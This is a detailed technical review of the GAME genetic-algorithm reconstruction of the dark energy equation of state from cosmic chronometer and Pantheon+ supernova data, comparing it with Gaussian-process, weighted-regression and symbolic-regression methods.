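Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris say they left out the correlations as an extra test of robustness and to stay as agnostic as possible, since including them brings in extra information. This argument is weak because assuming no correlation is also an assumption, and they acknowledge that it is false for some of the points. The extra information concerns stellar models, so using it would not make the result depend on a theory of dark energy. Their supernova analysis uses the full correlations, and they list doing the same for chronometers as a key next step. Other reconstructions already do so, including *Gaussian process reconstruction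 of scalar field dynamics from recent cosmological data* (2026).

An error that raises every H by the same percentage cancels out of w(z), so it does no harm. GAME's choice to count such an error as noise is cautious in that respect.

An error whose size changes with redshift tilts the curve. Moresco and colleagues estimate an additional error of 5.4 per cent at z = 0.2 and 2.3 per cent at z = 1.5. If the standard model is true with a matter density of 0.30, and this error varies linearly with redshift and raises every measurement, the calculated w is −1.02 today, close to the true value of −1, but −2.5 at z = 1.5. If the error lowers every measurement instead, w is −0.98 today and −0.46 at z = 1.5. Averaging over more formulas cannot reveal the tilt, because every formula is fitted to the same data.

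The choice has little effect on the published value of w(0) but greatly affects the rest of the curve. When the correlations are included, scaling the shared errors by the measured values of H makes the fitted curve too low. *Magnetized strange quark matter in hypersurface-homogeneous f(R,T) cosmology* reports that this biases H0 by 1.3 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and avoids the bias by scaling the errors with a reference curve instead.

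### The matter density and the loss of precision

GAME calculates w(z) once with Planck's matter density, 0.315, and once with DESI's, 0.295. The table shows what happens if the standard model is exactly true, the measured H(z) is perfect, and the only mistake is using one of these values when the other is correct. The second column is for a matter density of 0.315.

| Redshift | Dark energy's share of the total density | w if one assumes 0.295 and the truth is 0.315 | w if one assumes 0.315 and the truth is 0.295 |
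| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69% | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| 0.5 | 39% | −0.91 | −1.11 |
| 1 | 21% | −0.81 | −1.29 |
| 1.5 | 12% | −0.69 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 7% | −0.56 | −4.27 |

The choice of matter density hardly affects the result for today. The curve that gives −0.963 with DESI's value would give about −0.99 with Planck's. At z = 1.5, the same difference of 0.02 in matter density is enough to produce a large apparent change in dark energy. Overestimating the matter density also causes a much larger error than underestimating it, because subtracting too much matter leaves a small remainder to divide by.

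As expected from the table, GAME's two reconstructed w(z) curves stay close to −1 up to about z = 1 and separate at higher redshift. Their error bands become very wide there, and beyond about z = 1.5 the data no longer usefully constrain w. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris rightly give no weight to the apparent departure from −1 in that range.

They attribute the loss of precision to the dark energy density tending to zero at high redshift. In the standard model the density stays constant and only its share of the total falls, but that is enough to make the subtraction unreliable. At z = 1.5, where dark energy is 12 per cent of the total, an error of 10 per cent in H means an error of about 160 per cent in the dark energy density. The four chronometers between z = 1.3 and z = 1.53 together fix H to about 6 per cent at best, so the error in the density is still nearly as large as the density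 itself. The reconstructed density can then easily reach zero, where the formula for w breaks down, and better averaging of formulas can't fix this.

The choice of matter density is also somewhat circular. Planck's values for today's universe come from fitting the standard model to patterns it measured in the microwave background, as Favale and colleagues note for H0. DESI's 0.295 also comes from a fit of the standard model. If dark energy has changed over time, both densities could be wrong, and the w(z) that GAME calculates from them would be wrong too.

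The calculation is still a fair consistency test. If the standard model is true, its matter density combined with a correct H(z) must give w = −1 at every redshift, so a clear failure would count against the model. But the calculation would not give the real w(z). That would require measuring the matter density without assuming how dark energy behaves, or fitting the matter density and w together.

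### Newer chronometers

At the end of the June talk, Peronaci proposed waiting for new chronometer points that might reveal departures from the standard model. Several new points had already appeared by then, but GAME's data include none of them.

Two measurements use galaxies in clusters. *An independent estimate of H(z) at z = 0.5* (2025) gives 72.1, with a statistical error of 33.9 and a systematic error of 7.3. *Cosmic chronometers with galaxy clusters* (2025) uses 38 galaxies in three clusters and finds 66 at z = 0.54, with a statistical error of +81 or −29. Neither measurement would noticeably change GAME's curve.

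Loubser (2025), in *Measuring the expansion history of the Universe with DESI Cosmic Chronometers*, by contrast used 360,000 galaxies. At z = 0.46 this gave H = 88.5, with a statistical error of only 0.6 but a systematic error of 12.3. The values at z = 0.67 and z = 0.83 are 119.5 and 108.3, also with systematic errors of about 14 per cent. More galaxies will not improve a measurement like the one at z = 0.46 until the stellar models improve.

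*New H(z) measurement at Redshift = 0.12 with DESI Data Release 1* (2026) reports 71.3 ± 4.2. Its 6 per cent error is smaller than any in GAME's data, where the value at the same redshift is 68.6 ± 26.2. The systematic part, which comes from varying the redshift bins and the star formation history, is only about 3 per cent, compared with Loubser's 14 per cent, so it would be unwise to weight the two points by their quoted errors.

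*Cosmography with DESI-DR1 Cosmic Chronometers* (2026) also uses DESI galaxies, but describes H(z) by its value and derivatives at a central redshift. Its data do not constrain the jerk, the term that governs how the slope of H(z) changes. GAME's roughness penalty acts on this same property, so with current data the penalty may affect how the curve bends more than the galaxy data do.

A precise measurement at low redshift helps GAME more than a single data point usually would, because it constrains the end of the curve that gives w(0) and H0. If the error bar on the new value at z = 0.12 is right, adding that value to the 33 points would reduce the ordinary fit's error on w from 0.55 to 0.43. Adding Loubser's three values as well would reduce it only to 0.41.

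## What GAME finds from supernovae

GAME has many more measurements from supernovae than from cosmic chronometers, and they are more precise. But they are measurements of distance, so computing w(z) takes two derivatives. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris again find agreement with the standard model, with w = −0.995 ± 0.024 at z = 0.02. The agreement is credible, but the error bar is probably about four times too small.

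### Distances from exploding stars

A Type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. These explosions reach similar luminosities, so one that looks fainter is usually farther away. Hoyt, Rubin and colleagues (2026) report in *Union3.1* that the luminosities still vary by about 40 per cent, which makes a distance uncertain by about 20 per cent. Supernovae that fade slowly are brighter than average and red ones are dimmer, and correcting for both reduces the distance uncertainty to about 7 per cent.

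Astronomers express the result as a distance modulus, μ, the difference between how bright the supernova looks (m) and how bright it would look from 10 parsecs, or 33 light years (M). Both are in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers are fainter. Adding 5 to μ means ten times the distance, and adding 0.1 means about 5 per cent more. With the corrections that Brout, Scolnic and colleagues (2022), in *The Pantheon+ Analysis*, fitted to their data, it is

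μ = m − M + 0.15x − 3.1c,

where x measures how slowly the supernova fades and c how red it is. If c is 0.1, for example, the colour correction brings the supernova 13 per cent closer.

Two smaller corrections follow. Supernovae in massive galaxies still come out 5 to 10 per cent too luminous after the first two corrections, and astronomers don't fully understand why. Surveys also miss the fainter supernovae near the limit of what they can detect, and Brout and colleagues estimate the resulting bias with simulations that assume the standard model. GAME's input is therefore not completely model-independent, but in earlier tests this assumption had a negligible effect.

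No one can calculate the absolute magnitude of a supernova, M, from theory. An error in M shifts every distance modulus μ by the same amount, so it cannot be distinguished from a change in the Hubble constant, H0. GAME removes this unknown constant offset from each candidate formula, so here too it cannot determine H0.

### The Pantheon+ sample

GAME uses the joint data release of Pantheon+, a compilation of 18 supernova surveys, and SH0ES, a project that measures H0. The release contains 1,701 light curves, or records of brightness over time, of 1,550 supernovae between z = 0.001 and z = 2.26. Of these, 81 belong to supernovae in nearby galaxies whose distances SH0ES measured with pulsating stars called Cepheids. GAME drops these 81 light curves because they serve only to fix M.

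GAME also drops all supernovae below z = 0.023. Galaxies have their own motions of a few hundred kilometres per second, which change their redshifts. A motion of 240 kilometres per second, the figure Brout and colleagues use, causes a distance error of 8 per cent at z = 0.01 and 3.5 per cent at z = 0.023. SH0ES uses the same cut to measure H0, but most dark energy studies use a looser one. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) keeps everything above z = 0.01, which leaves 1,590 entries. The stricter cut is reasonable, though it removes some of the low-redshift data that determine w today.

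Unlike the chronometer analysis, the supernova analysis accounts for shared errors. If a telescope's calibration is off, all its supernovae appear too bright or all appear too faint. Brout and colleagues therefore provide a covariance matrix, a table of how the errors of every pair of light curves vary together. Suppose two supernovae have errors of 0.1 magnitudes with a correlation of 0.8, and a curve misses both by 0.1. Treating the errors as independent gives χ² = 2. With the correlation, χ² is 1.1 if both misses are in the same direction, as a calibration error could cause, and 10 if they are in opposite directions, which a calibration error can't explain.

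The matrix makes the search slow because each χ² takes over a million multiplications, compared with a few dozen for the chronometers. This is presumably why GAME uses smaller populations and fewer generations here.

### From distance to w(z)

The distance in μ is the luminosity distance D_L, which equals 1 + z times the distance to the galaxy today. In a flat universe, that distance is c times the integral of 1/H from redshift 0 to z, where c is now the speed of light. Differentiating undoes the integral and gives the formula that Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris use:

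H(z) = [c(1+z)/D_L(z)] / [(ln 10/5) μ′(z) − 1/(1+z)].

The table shows the values for the standard model with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30.

| Redshift | μ | Slope μ′ | H | Drop in H if μ′ is 1% too steep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.023 | 35.01 | 96 | 71 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 40.50 | 9.9 | 79 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 44.10 | 2.7 | 123 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 45.96 | 1.3 | 208 | 2.1% |

This first step is fairly safe, since an error in the slope grows only modestly on its way to H. The second step is much harder. If D is today's distance in units of c/H0, then H/H0 = 1/D′ and

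H′/H0 = −D″/(D′)².

The formula for w contains H′, so it depends on the second derivative of the distance. If a reconstruction had a 0.1 per cent ripple in distance, with the frequency of sin(10z), magnitudes would shift by only 0.002, while a single supernova scatters by about 0.15. Near z = 1, the same ripple would change H by up to 1.4 per cent and w by about 0.8 in either direction.

### The steep end of the curve

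At small redshifts, distance is proportional to redshift, so μ is 5 log₁₀ z plus a constant. Its slope is

μ′(z) ≈ (5/ln 10)/z ≈ 2.17/z,

which becomes infinite at z = 0. A small percentage error in the slope is therefore a large error in absolute terms. In GAME's reconstruction, the gap between the recovered slope and the standard model's is unstable at the lowest redshifts and settles only from about z = 0.25, where the true slope has fallen to about 10. Beyond that point, GAME's slope is visibly smoother than the baseline's.

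Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris are right that both methods recover the 1/z growth, which magnifies tiny errors, but those errors still matter for w. If μ′ were 1 per cent too steep throughout the low-redshift range, distance would grow as z^1.01 instead of z. H would then fall slowly with redshift when it should rise, and w at z = 0.02 would come out near −1.5.

The steepness also weakens the roughness penalty, which depends on the second derivative, because that derivative grows as 1/z² towards z = 0. From z = 0.023 upwards, the true curve has a roughness of about 130,000. Half of that comes from redshifts below 0.029, and less than a thousandth from beyond z = 0.25. A ripple of 0.02 magnitudes with the frequency of sin(10z) would ruin the estimate of w at z = 1 but add only about 4 to the roughness, whereas changing the coefficient of the logarithm by 1 per cent changes it by about 2,600.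 So the penalty mostly measures how a formula bends at the lowest redshifts, and it favours formulas that bend too little there.

A simple remedy would be to reconstruct μ − 5 log₁₀ z, which is smooth down to z = 0. This would build in the proportionality between distance and redshift, which holds there regardless of dark energy. Bogdanos and Nesseris handled the same problem in 2009 by adding an artificial data point at small redshift, but GAME imposes no constraint there.

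### What GAME recovers

The H(z) that GAME derives from supernovae follows the standard model over the whole range. At low and intermediate redshifts, its error band is narrower than the one from chronometers, even though chronometers measure H(z) directly. At high redshifts, it is more stable than the baseline's.

GAME then computes w(z) using the Planck and DESI matter densities, as it did for the chronometers, and a third value, 0.334, from Pantheon+ itself. All three curves stay close to −1 up to about z = 0.7. Beyond about z = 1 they diverge and their error bands widen, for the same reason as with the chronometers. The Pantheon+ density is not independent evidence, because it comes from fitting the standard model to the same supernovae.

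Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris highlight the result w(0.02) = −0.995 ± 0.024, obtained using Planck's matter density. They note that this is an extrapolation, because the data start at z = 0.023. Extending a smooth curve by 0.003 is harmless. The larger problem is that the recovered slope has not yet settled at z = 0.02, which is at the edge of the data.

### Testing the error bar

The choice of matter density shifts w by more than its published error. The curve that gives w = −0.995 with Planck's density would give about −0.97 with DESI's and −1.03 with Pantheon+'s. Planck's density probably gives the tightest result because it has the smallest uncertainty, 0.007, which contributes about 0.011 to the error on w. The Pantheon+ density has an uncertainty of 0.018, which alone would contribute 0.029, more than the whole published error.

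Without Planck's share, the reconstruction's error is 0.021, which corresponds to knowing the slope of H(z) at z = 0.02 to about 4 per cent. Measuring w(0.02) to within 0.024 requires knowing the slope of μ at low redshift to about 0.05 per cent. A slope error of that size changes μ by less than 0.002 magnitudes between z = 0.023 and z = 0.1. Averaging 700 supernovae that each scatter by 0.15 magnitudes gives a mean accurate only to about 0.006 magnitudes, even before counting any shared errors. The data therefore can't provide the precision that GAME reports.

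The fits by Brout and colleagues to the same compilation point the same way:

| Data | Assumption about w | w today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supernovae | Constant | −0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Supernovae | Changes with time | −0.93 ± 0.15 |
| Supernovae and Planck | Constant | −0.982 (+0.022, −0.038) |
| Supernovae and Planck | Changes with time | −0.85 (+0.09, −0.10) |

The fits that let w change with time use the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula. The first two rows leave the matter density free, which explains much of the width of their error ranges. GAME fixes the matter density, so we should compare it with a fit that does the same. In the supernova fits, the error on the matter density is 0.018 if w is fixed at −1 and about 0.066 if w is free. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, fixing the density shrinks the error on w by the same ratio, from 0.14 to about 0.04.

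So a fit that assumes a constant w and a known matter density would still have a larger error than GAME, which assumes no formula for w, not even a constant. Letting w change should make its value today less certain, as in the last row. That row uses all of Planck's data, not only its matter density, and still has an error about four times GAME's.

Several features of GAME's error calculation could explain the difference. Its rule for slope errors can understate them, and an accurate rule matters even more for a second derivative. The spread between the 80 runs leaves out the effect of the grammar, which they all share, and squaring the weights could shrink that spread by a factor of up to 9. The treatment of H0 could also explain the difference. At z = 0 the formula for H(z) divides infinity by infinity, and Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris don't say which value of H0 they use to compute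 w. An error of 1 per cent in H0 would move w(0.02) by about 0.01.

They also have not tested this calculation on mock supernovae, and their other mock tests needed only one derivative. Running it on mock distances generated from the standard model, with the Pantheon+ redshifts and covariance matrix, would show how much w(0.02) scatters.

Until then, −1.0 ± 0.1 is a safer reading. Its error is still about a fifth of the ±0.5 that the chronometers support, so the number and quality of the supernovae more than make up for the extra derivative. A fit that combines Pantheon+ with DESI and the microwave background, and lets w change, gives a w today of −0.84 ± 0.06. GAME's result is compatible with both that fit and a cosmological constant if its error is 0.1, but an error of 0.024 would seem to put it in conflict with the fit, even though both use the same supernovae.

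### Recalibrated supernovae

GAME uses the Pantheon+ distances from 2022. In January 2026, Hoyt and colleagues reported that Pantheon+ had underestimated the masses of host galaxies below z = 0.15, typically by a factor of about four. Correcting the masses moves 114 of 713 nearby supernovae from the low-mass group to the high-mass group, which changes their distance moduli by 0.073 magnitudes on average. The average change over all the nearby supernovae is 0.012 magnitudes.

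That is small compared with the scatter of a single supernova, but it affects the nearby supernovae together, so averaging does not remove it. In the standard-model fit, it raises the matter density from 0.332 to 0.342. By the conversion used above, it would raise a constant w by about 0.02 if the matter density were fixed, which is almost as large as GAME's published error. Its effect on w(0.02) could be larger or smaller, because GAME's curve can bend in ways that a constant w does not allow. Hoyt and colleagues made the correction by adjusting one column of the public data file, so GAME would be easy to rerun with the new values.

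In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a different sample of about 1,600 supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey and 200 nearby ones. They also found that the software treats dust using an outdated approximation, which was also used in Pantheon+. This approximation changes distance moduli by about 0.01 magnitudes, mainly through the simulations that correct for missed supernovae.

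The table uses figures from Hoyt and colleagues to show how the revisions changed the three main samples. The last two columns give the strength of the evidence against a cosmological constant when each sample is combined with DESI and microwave background data.

| Sample | Matter density before | After | Evidence before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pantheon+ | 0.332 | 0.342 | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
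| Union3 | 0.356 | 0.344 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 0.352 | 0.330 | 4.2σ | 3.4σ |

Popovic and colleagues get 3.2σ for the last sample, using a different selection of microwave-background data. The samples now agree much better, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Pantheon+ and Union3 share over three quarters of their supernovae.

The Pantheon+ revision corrects the galaxy masses but not the dust approximation or the calibration. In the Dark Energy Survey sample, fixing the dust error alone raised the matter density from 0.352 to 0.369, and recalibrating then lowered it to 0.330, so a partial correction can move a result in the wrong direction. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) mentions work in progress to combine the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey sample with Pantheon+, which would give GAME a better data set than either version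 of Pantheon+ alone.

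## How other methods reconstruct the same history

GAME is one of several ways to reconstruct the expansion history without choosing a single formula beforehand. The best-known alternative, the Gaussian process, gives the error on a slope directly, which GAME does not. Weighted function regression averages formulas much as GAME does, but with a penalty fixed in advance. Exhaustive symbolic regression tries every short formula, so its result does not depend on chance in the search. The GAME preprint does not compare GAME with any of these methods.

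### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It treats the curve's values at different redshifts as random numbers that follow bell curves and are correlated with each other. A function called the kernel sets the correlations. The most common choice is the squared exponential,

k(z, z′) = σ² exp[−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²],

where σ is the typical size of the curve's variations and ℓ is roughly the distance in redshift over which it changes. Nearby values are strongly correlated, so smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones. Measurements narrow the distribution. The mean of what remains is the reconstructed curve, and its width is the error band.

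If the curve's values are normally distributed, so is its slope, and differentiating the kernel gives the slope's mean and error. Seikel and Clarkson draw the curve and its derivatives from their joint distribution thousands of times and compute w for each draw. The resulting error on w includes the correlations between errors in the curve's height and slope, which GAME's rule for measurement error leaves out.

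The two measurements used earlier were 113 ± 10 at z = 1 and 248 ± 20 at z = 2. A Gaussian process with σ = 200, ℓ = 2 and a starting mean of zero gives a slope of 131 ± 23 halfway between them. A straight line through the points has a slope of 135 ± 22, where the error is √(10² + 20²). GAME's rule would use the slope of the error band, whose half-width grows from 10 to 20, so it would give a measurement error of only 10. At z = 0, far from both points, the Gaussian process gives H = −9 ± 63, and the large error bar shows that this estimate is useless.

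The usual way to choose σ and ℓ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the curves the process allows. Its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + C)⁻¹y − ½ ln|K + C| + constant,

where y is the list of measurements, K holds the kernel's values for each pair of redshifts and C holds the measurement errors. The first term rewards a close fit. The second penalises a process so flexible that it could have fitted almost anything. Together they do the job that the L-curve does in GAME, and they follow from the rules of probability instead of the shape of a plot.

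The two methods are more similar than they look. Among all smooth curves, the one with the lowest χ² + λR is a cubic smoothing spline, which is a chain of cubic pieces joined smoothly. This spline is also the mean of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel, and a computer can find it almost instantly. Fitting one to GAME's data with GAME's λ would show what the genetic search adds. If the two slopes were nearly the same, the search would be using much more computing time to get nearly the same result.

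### The dispute over kernels

Much of the debate about Gaussian processes concerns the Matérn family of kernels, whose smoothness is set by a number ν. Curves from a Matérn kernel have n derivatives only if ν is greater than n. Calculating w from H(z) takes one derivative and so needs ν above 1, while calculating it from distances takes two and needs ν above 2. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. For the same σ and ℓ, the typical slope before fitting any data is 1.73 times that of the squared exponential with ν = 3/2, 1.29 times with ν = 5/2 and 1.13 times with ν = 9/2.

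In tests by Seikel and Clarkson, the Matérn kernel with ν = 9/2 was the one that gave realistic error bands for the standard model, and it also did so for their "smooth" history. In their example of the "peak" history, the squared exponential kernel clearly missed the peak, while the true curve stayed inside the 95 per cent band for all three Matérn kernels.

Later work has not settled on one kernel. *Towards a model-independent reconstruction approach for late-time Hubble data* (2021) found ν = 5/2 best among simple kernels for both chronometers and supernovae. It then searched a larger set with a genetic algorithm, which selected a mixture of ν = 5/2 and the squared exponential. *Reconstruction of dark energy using DESI DR2* (2025) adopts ν = 9/2, and *Gaussian process reconstruction of scalar field dynamics from recent cosmological data* calls ν = 7/2 the best balance for H(z) and its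 derivatives.

The choice of kernel affects a Gaussian-process reconstruction. *Hierarchical Gaussian-process reconstruction of late-time expansion with DESI BAO* (2026) finds that smoother Matérn kernels give a lower H0 and suppress local features in the slope, so it reports results for the whole sequence of kernels. *Derivative hierarchy as the origin of kernel-dependent trends in Gaussian process reconstructions* (2026) compares kernels on 32 chronometers and argues that the differences show sensitivity to an assumption, not bias, because nobody knows the true history. That is reasonable for real data, but tests on mock data, where the true history is known, can still show which kernels give reliable error bars.

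Papers also disagree about the starting mean for a Gaussian process. Most analyses set it to zero, and *Gaussian process reconstruction of scalar field dynamics from recent cosmological data* defends this as a way to reduce prior bias. The hierarchical paper calls the mean "a modelling choice with physical content". This view is more convincing because H(z) is never near zero, so a zero mean pulls the curve down wherever data are scarce, including at the ends of the range.

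One response is to average over kernels, much as GAME averages over formulas. *Kernel-, mean- and noise-marginalised Gaussian processes for exoplanet transits and H0 inference* (2023) does this and gets H0 = 66 ± 6 from chronometers. The best-supported kernel was linear, meaning it produces only straight lines. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a straight line fits the chronometer data almost as well as the standard model does.

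Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris mention this sensitivity as a drawback of Gaussian processes, and say that genetic algorithms return explicit formulas that are easier to interpret. GAME does not fully share either advantage. Choosing its grammar and λ is like choosing a kernel, but these choices are harder to vary one at a time. Its final H(z) is a weighted sum of up to 150 formulas, which is explicit but very hard to interpret.

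### Reconstructing the dark energy density

In *Latent-Space Gaussian Processes for Dark-Energy Reconstruction from Observational H(z) Data*, Jiang, Hong and Zhang (2026) apply a Gaussian process to the dark energy density divided by its value today. This ratio, f(z), is 1 at all redshifts in the standard model. For each candidate f, they compute H(z) from the Friedmann equation and compare it with the data. They also run the usual version, which applies the Gaussian process to H(z), and a third version that applies it to the logarithm of f. Using the logarithm keeps the density positive, so w can't diverge where f passes through zero. But it also excludes a negative density by assumption, and they treat this version as a sensitivity check.

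Their 37 chronometers appear to be GAME's 33 plus four newer ones (Loubser's three and the cluster measurement at z = 0.5). They treat the errors as independent, as GAME does, but some of their error bars are smaller than GAME's. At z = 0.179, for example, they use 75 ± 4, where GAME uses 78.0 ± 6.2.

Both main versions agree with the standard model. To compare them, Jiang and colleagues estimate how well each predicts every measurement from the other 36. The summed log-probabilities differ by less than 1, and they regard a difference below 4 as small. The version based on f has narrower error bands, but it doesn't predict the measurements meaningfully better, so the extra precision comes from the assumptions. The best kernel for f also changes with the values assumed for H0 and the matter density.

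The two versions differ most beyond z = 1.5, where random draws from one typically differ from draws from the other by 4.2 to 4.5 times today's dark energy density. This difference includes the uncertainty of each version as well as any real disagreement between them.

Jiang and colleagues then used mock data to test whether better measurements would help. They generated 20 sets of random errors for the standard model and 20 for a universe with changing dark energy, then repeated this with measurements beyond z = 1.5 that were twice as dense and had errors half as large. The gap between the versions fell from 2.0–3.0 to 0.9–1.4. They conclude that sparse data are the main limitation, not the choice between f and H. This is plausible, although better data would in any case shrink a gap that includes random error.

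Their universe with changing dark energy has w₀ = −0.9 and wₐ = −0.4. With H0 and the matter density fixed, this changes H(z) by at most about 1 per cent. At the real data's precision, the two true curves would differ by well under 1 in χ² on average, too little to distinguish them with a single set of chronometers. Even when the standard model was true, both versions sometimes showed apparent 1σ departures from it. For some combinations of method and assumed parameters, the 68 per cent ranges may also have excluded the true values too often.

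Plotting f(z), as this work does, from GAME's existing H(z) would show how much the data constrain dark energy before differentiation adds noise.

### Weighted function regression

The closest relative of GAME is weighted function regression. González-Fuentes and Gómez-Valent (2025), in *Reconstruction of dark energy and late-time cosmic expansion*, start with a constant w and add powers of z/(1+z) one at a time. The first addition gives the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula, and each further term adds one free number and allows another bend. They fit every formula to the data and combine the results with weights proportional to

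exp[−(χ² + 2n)/2],

where n is the number of free parameters. The quantity χ² + 2n is the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models of different complexity. GAME's weights have the same form, with λR in place of 2n.

Suppose the fits give these values:

| Formula for w | Free numbers in w | χ² | χ² + 2n | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 110 | 112 | 0.01 |
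| Chevallier–Polarski–Linder | 2 | 100 | 104 | 0.59 |
| One more term | 3 | 99.5 | 105.5 | 0.28 |
| Two more terms | 4 | 99.3 | 107.3 | 0.11 |

The last two formulas fit best, but their extra terms improve χ² by less than the penalty of 2 per term. Both formulas still contribute to the average, so the result does not depend on stopping at exactly two terms.

The penalty of 2 per parameter is the same for every data set, so there is no need to tune λ or look for an elbow. Each formula also enters the average only once, whereas GAME counts a formula again every time a run finds it. González-Fuentes and Gómez-Valent start from w and integrate to get H(z), so they never differentiate a fitted curve. However, w must follow one of their series, and a narrow feature would need many terms, each with its own penalty.

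The error bands also differ. Weighted function regression combines the full range of curves that each formula allows, so the variance of the result is

Σ W_j [σ_j² + (f_j − f)²],

where σ_j is the error within formula j, f_j its average curve and f the overall average. The second part is the spread from the first version of GAME's preprint, with weights that are not squared. This is another reason to prefer that version. The first part has no equivalent for GAME's individual formulas.

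González-Fuentes and Gómez-Valent combine supernova data with data from DESI and the microwave background, and their result differs from GAME's. They find that w was below −1 in the past and rose above it at a redshift of about 0.4. They put the probability of this crossing between 96.21 and 99.97 per cent, depending on the supernova sample. They find no significant evidence that the dark energy density was negative at any redshift below about 2.5 to 3.

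These probabilities leave out the standard model, in which w is fixed at −1, because the series starts with a constant but adjustable w. If the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula improved χ² by 10.6 over the standard model, the same rule would give the standard model about 1/27 of that formula's weight. Including it would lower the 96 per cent by a few points, and the 99.97 per cent by much less if the improvement in χ² there is larger.

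### Trying every short formula

A genetic algorithm can miss a good formula. Exhaustive symbolic regression avoids this by fitting every formula of a given length that can be built from a chosen set of symbols. The result doesn't depend on a random seed, and the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. But the number of formulas grows very quickly with length, so the method is only practical for short ones.

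Such searches often rank formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula, its fitted constants and the remaining errors in the data. In the simplest version, a formula of k symbols from an alphabet of m adds k ln m to the score, or 2k ln m in units of χ². With an alphabet of eight, each symbol in the formula adds about 4.2 in units of χ².

Penalising a formula's length does not reliably limit its roughness. The formula sin(50x) has only four symbols but is extremely rough, while a polynomial with seven terms can be almost straight. GAME penalises roughness, which is a more direct way to get a stable slope. A penalty on length is better suited to finding a law that someone could recognise and test elsewhere.

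Borghetto, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery of a Simple Phantom-Crossing Dark Energy Parametrization*, applied an exhaustive search to w. They first described w by straight segments joined at two, three or four points, and found that four points were not worth the added complexity. They then generated all 87 distinct formulas of length four from their chosen symbols. For each one, they computed the expansion and the growth of structure in a modified theory of gravity that allows w to cross −1 safely. Only 21 formulas gave a valid result. Among the best was

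w(z) = w₀ √(1+z),

with w₀ = −0.793 today. It crosses −1 at z = 0.59. In the far future, w would approach zero, dark energy would thin out like matter, and the acceleration would end.

This formula has one free parameter and fits almost as well as the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula, which has two. Its χ² is 1,039.7, compared with 1,039.2 for the two-parameter formula and 1,053.2 for the standard model. Borghetto and colleagues also compare Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the values a model's parameters may take. The logarithm of the evidence for the one-parameter formula is 4.6 higher than for the standard model, which corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1, and a little over 1.5 higher than for the two-parameter formula.

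Those odds do not account for the search, because Borghetto and colleagues used the same data to pick the formula and to judge it. If all 87 formulas had been equally likely beforehand, the two best in their comparison, averaged over the whole list, would give odds of only about 2.6 to 1 against the standard model. The other formulas that fit well would raise this, but even if all 21 did as well as the best ones, the odds would be about 25 or 30 to 1.

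The result also depends on the supernova sample. The odds of 100 to 1 appear to come from Union3, since the standard model's evidence nearly matches the value they list for that sample. With Pantheon+, the sample GAME uses, the evidence for w made of straight segments was at most 0.9 above the standard model's, and the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula did slightly worse than the standard model. Their scale treats differences below 1 as inconclusive.

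### Searching for theories instead of curves

Two other genetic algorithms published in 2026 evolve candidate physical theories and compute the curves by solving each theory's equations, so they don't need the slope of a fitted curve. Their main difficulty is judging how much of an improved fit is due to the search.

In *CosmoGen*, Castelão and Tereno (2026) evolve formulas for the dark energy density with one free parameter, D. For each formula, the program modifies a standard cosmology code, computes the microwave background and runs a short fit. One search covers about 8,000 candidates and takes 240 hours on eight processors. Castelão and Tereno wanted models that ease two tensions, so the score rewarded a high H0 and a low S8, a measure of how clumpy matter is.

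From the 20 best candidates they chose the fifth, partly for its simple form and its resemblance to known models:

ρ(a) = A / (Da − ln(Da)),

where a = 1/(1+z) and A sets the density today. When D is very small, the density is almost constant. They then fitted this model again without rewarding it for easing the tensions. The S8 tension between Planck and KiDS, a survey that measures clumpiness from the distorted shapes of galaxies, was 1.1σ, compared with 2.8σ for the standard model. Planck's H0 rose from 67.9 ± 0.6 to 69.4, with an error of +1.3 or −1.7. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' evidence, weakly favoured the standard model with both data sets.

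The comparison of S8 looks unfair to the standard model. Castelão and Tereno use the same Planck data for both models, but list a logarithmic amplitude for the early universe's density ripples of 3.122 with the standard model and 3.044 with their own. The values differ by about 13 error bars, although a change in dark energy at late times should hardly affect this quantity. The two fits may have fixed another parameter at different values. S8 grows roughly as the square root of the amplitude, so the lower amplitude would reduce the standard model's S8 from 0.852 to about 0.820, which matches the new model's value. The standard model's tension would then be about 2.0σ, and most of the remaining improvement would come from wider errors. Castelão and Tereno also note that a later KiDS analysis had already reduced the tension to 0.73σ.

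They did not calculate the remaining Hubble tension. If the Hubble constant measured from nearby stars and supernovae is 73.0 ± 1.0 km/s/Mpc, the tension falls from about 4.3σ to 2.2σ. Without the wider error, it would fall only to about 3σ.

Artola and colleagues evolve two formulas at once, one for how a new field changes the strength of gravity and one for the field's potential energy. They ran the search 64 times, and every run fitted better than both the standard model and the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder (CPL) formula. The best pair lowered χ² by 16.6 relative to the standard model, compared with 10.6 for CPL. Most of the gain came from the supernovae and the SH0ES calibration, where χ² fell by 14.0. In this theory, gravity was 2 to 4 per cent stronger in parts of the past, which changes the brightness of supernovae by 0.035 to 0.06 magnitudes. Part of the improvement therefore comes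 from easing the disagreement over H0.

Artola and colleagues' average over runs has w below −1 beyond about z = 0.5 and consistent with −1 today. The average uses GAME's exponential weights without the roughness penalty, and its spread uses unsquared weights, as in the first version of GAME's preprint. They warn that their band omits the measurement errors, so the lack of a crossing to values above −1 is not a firm result.

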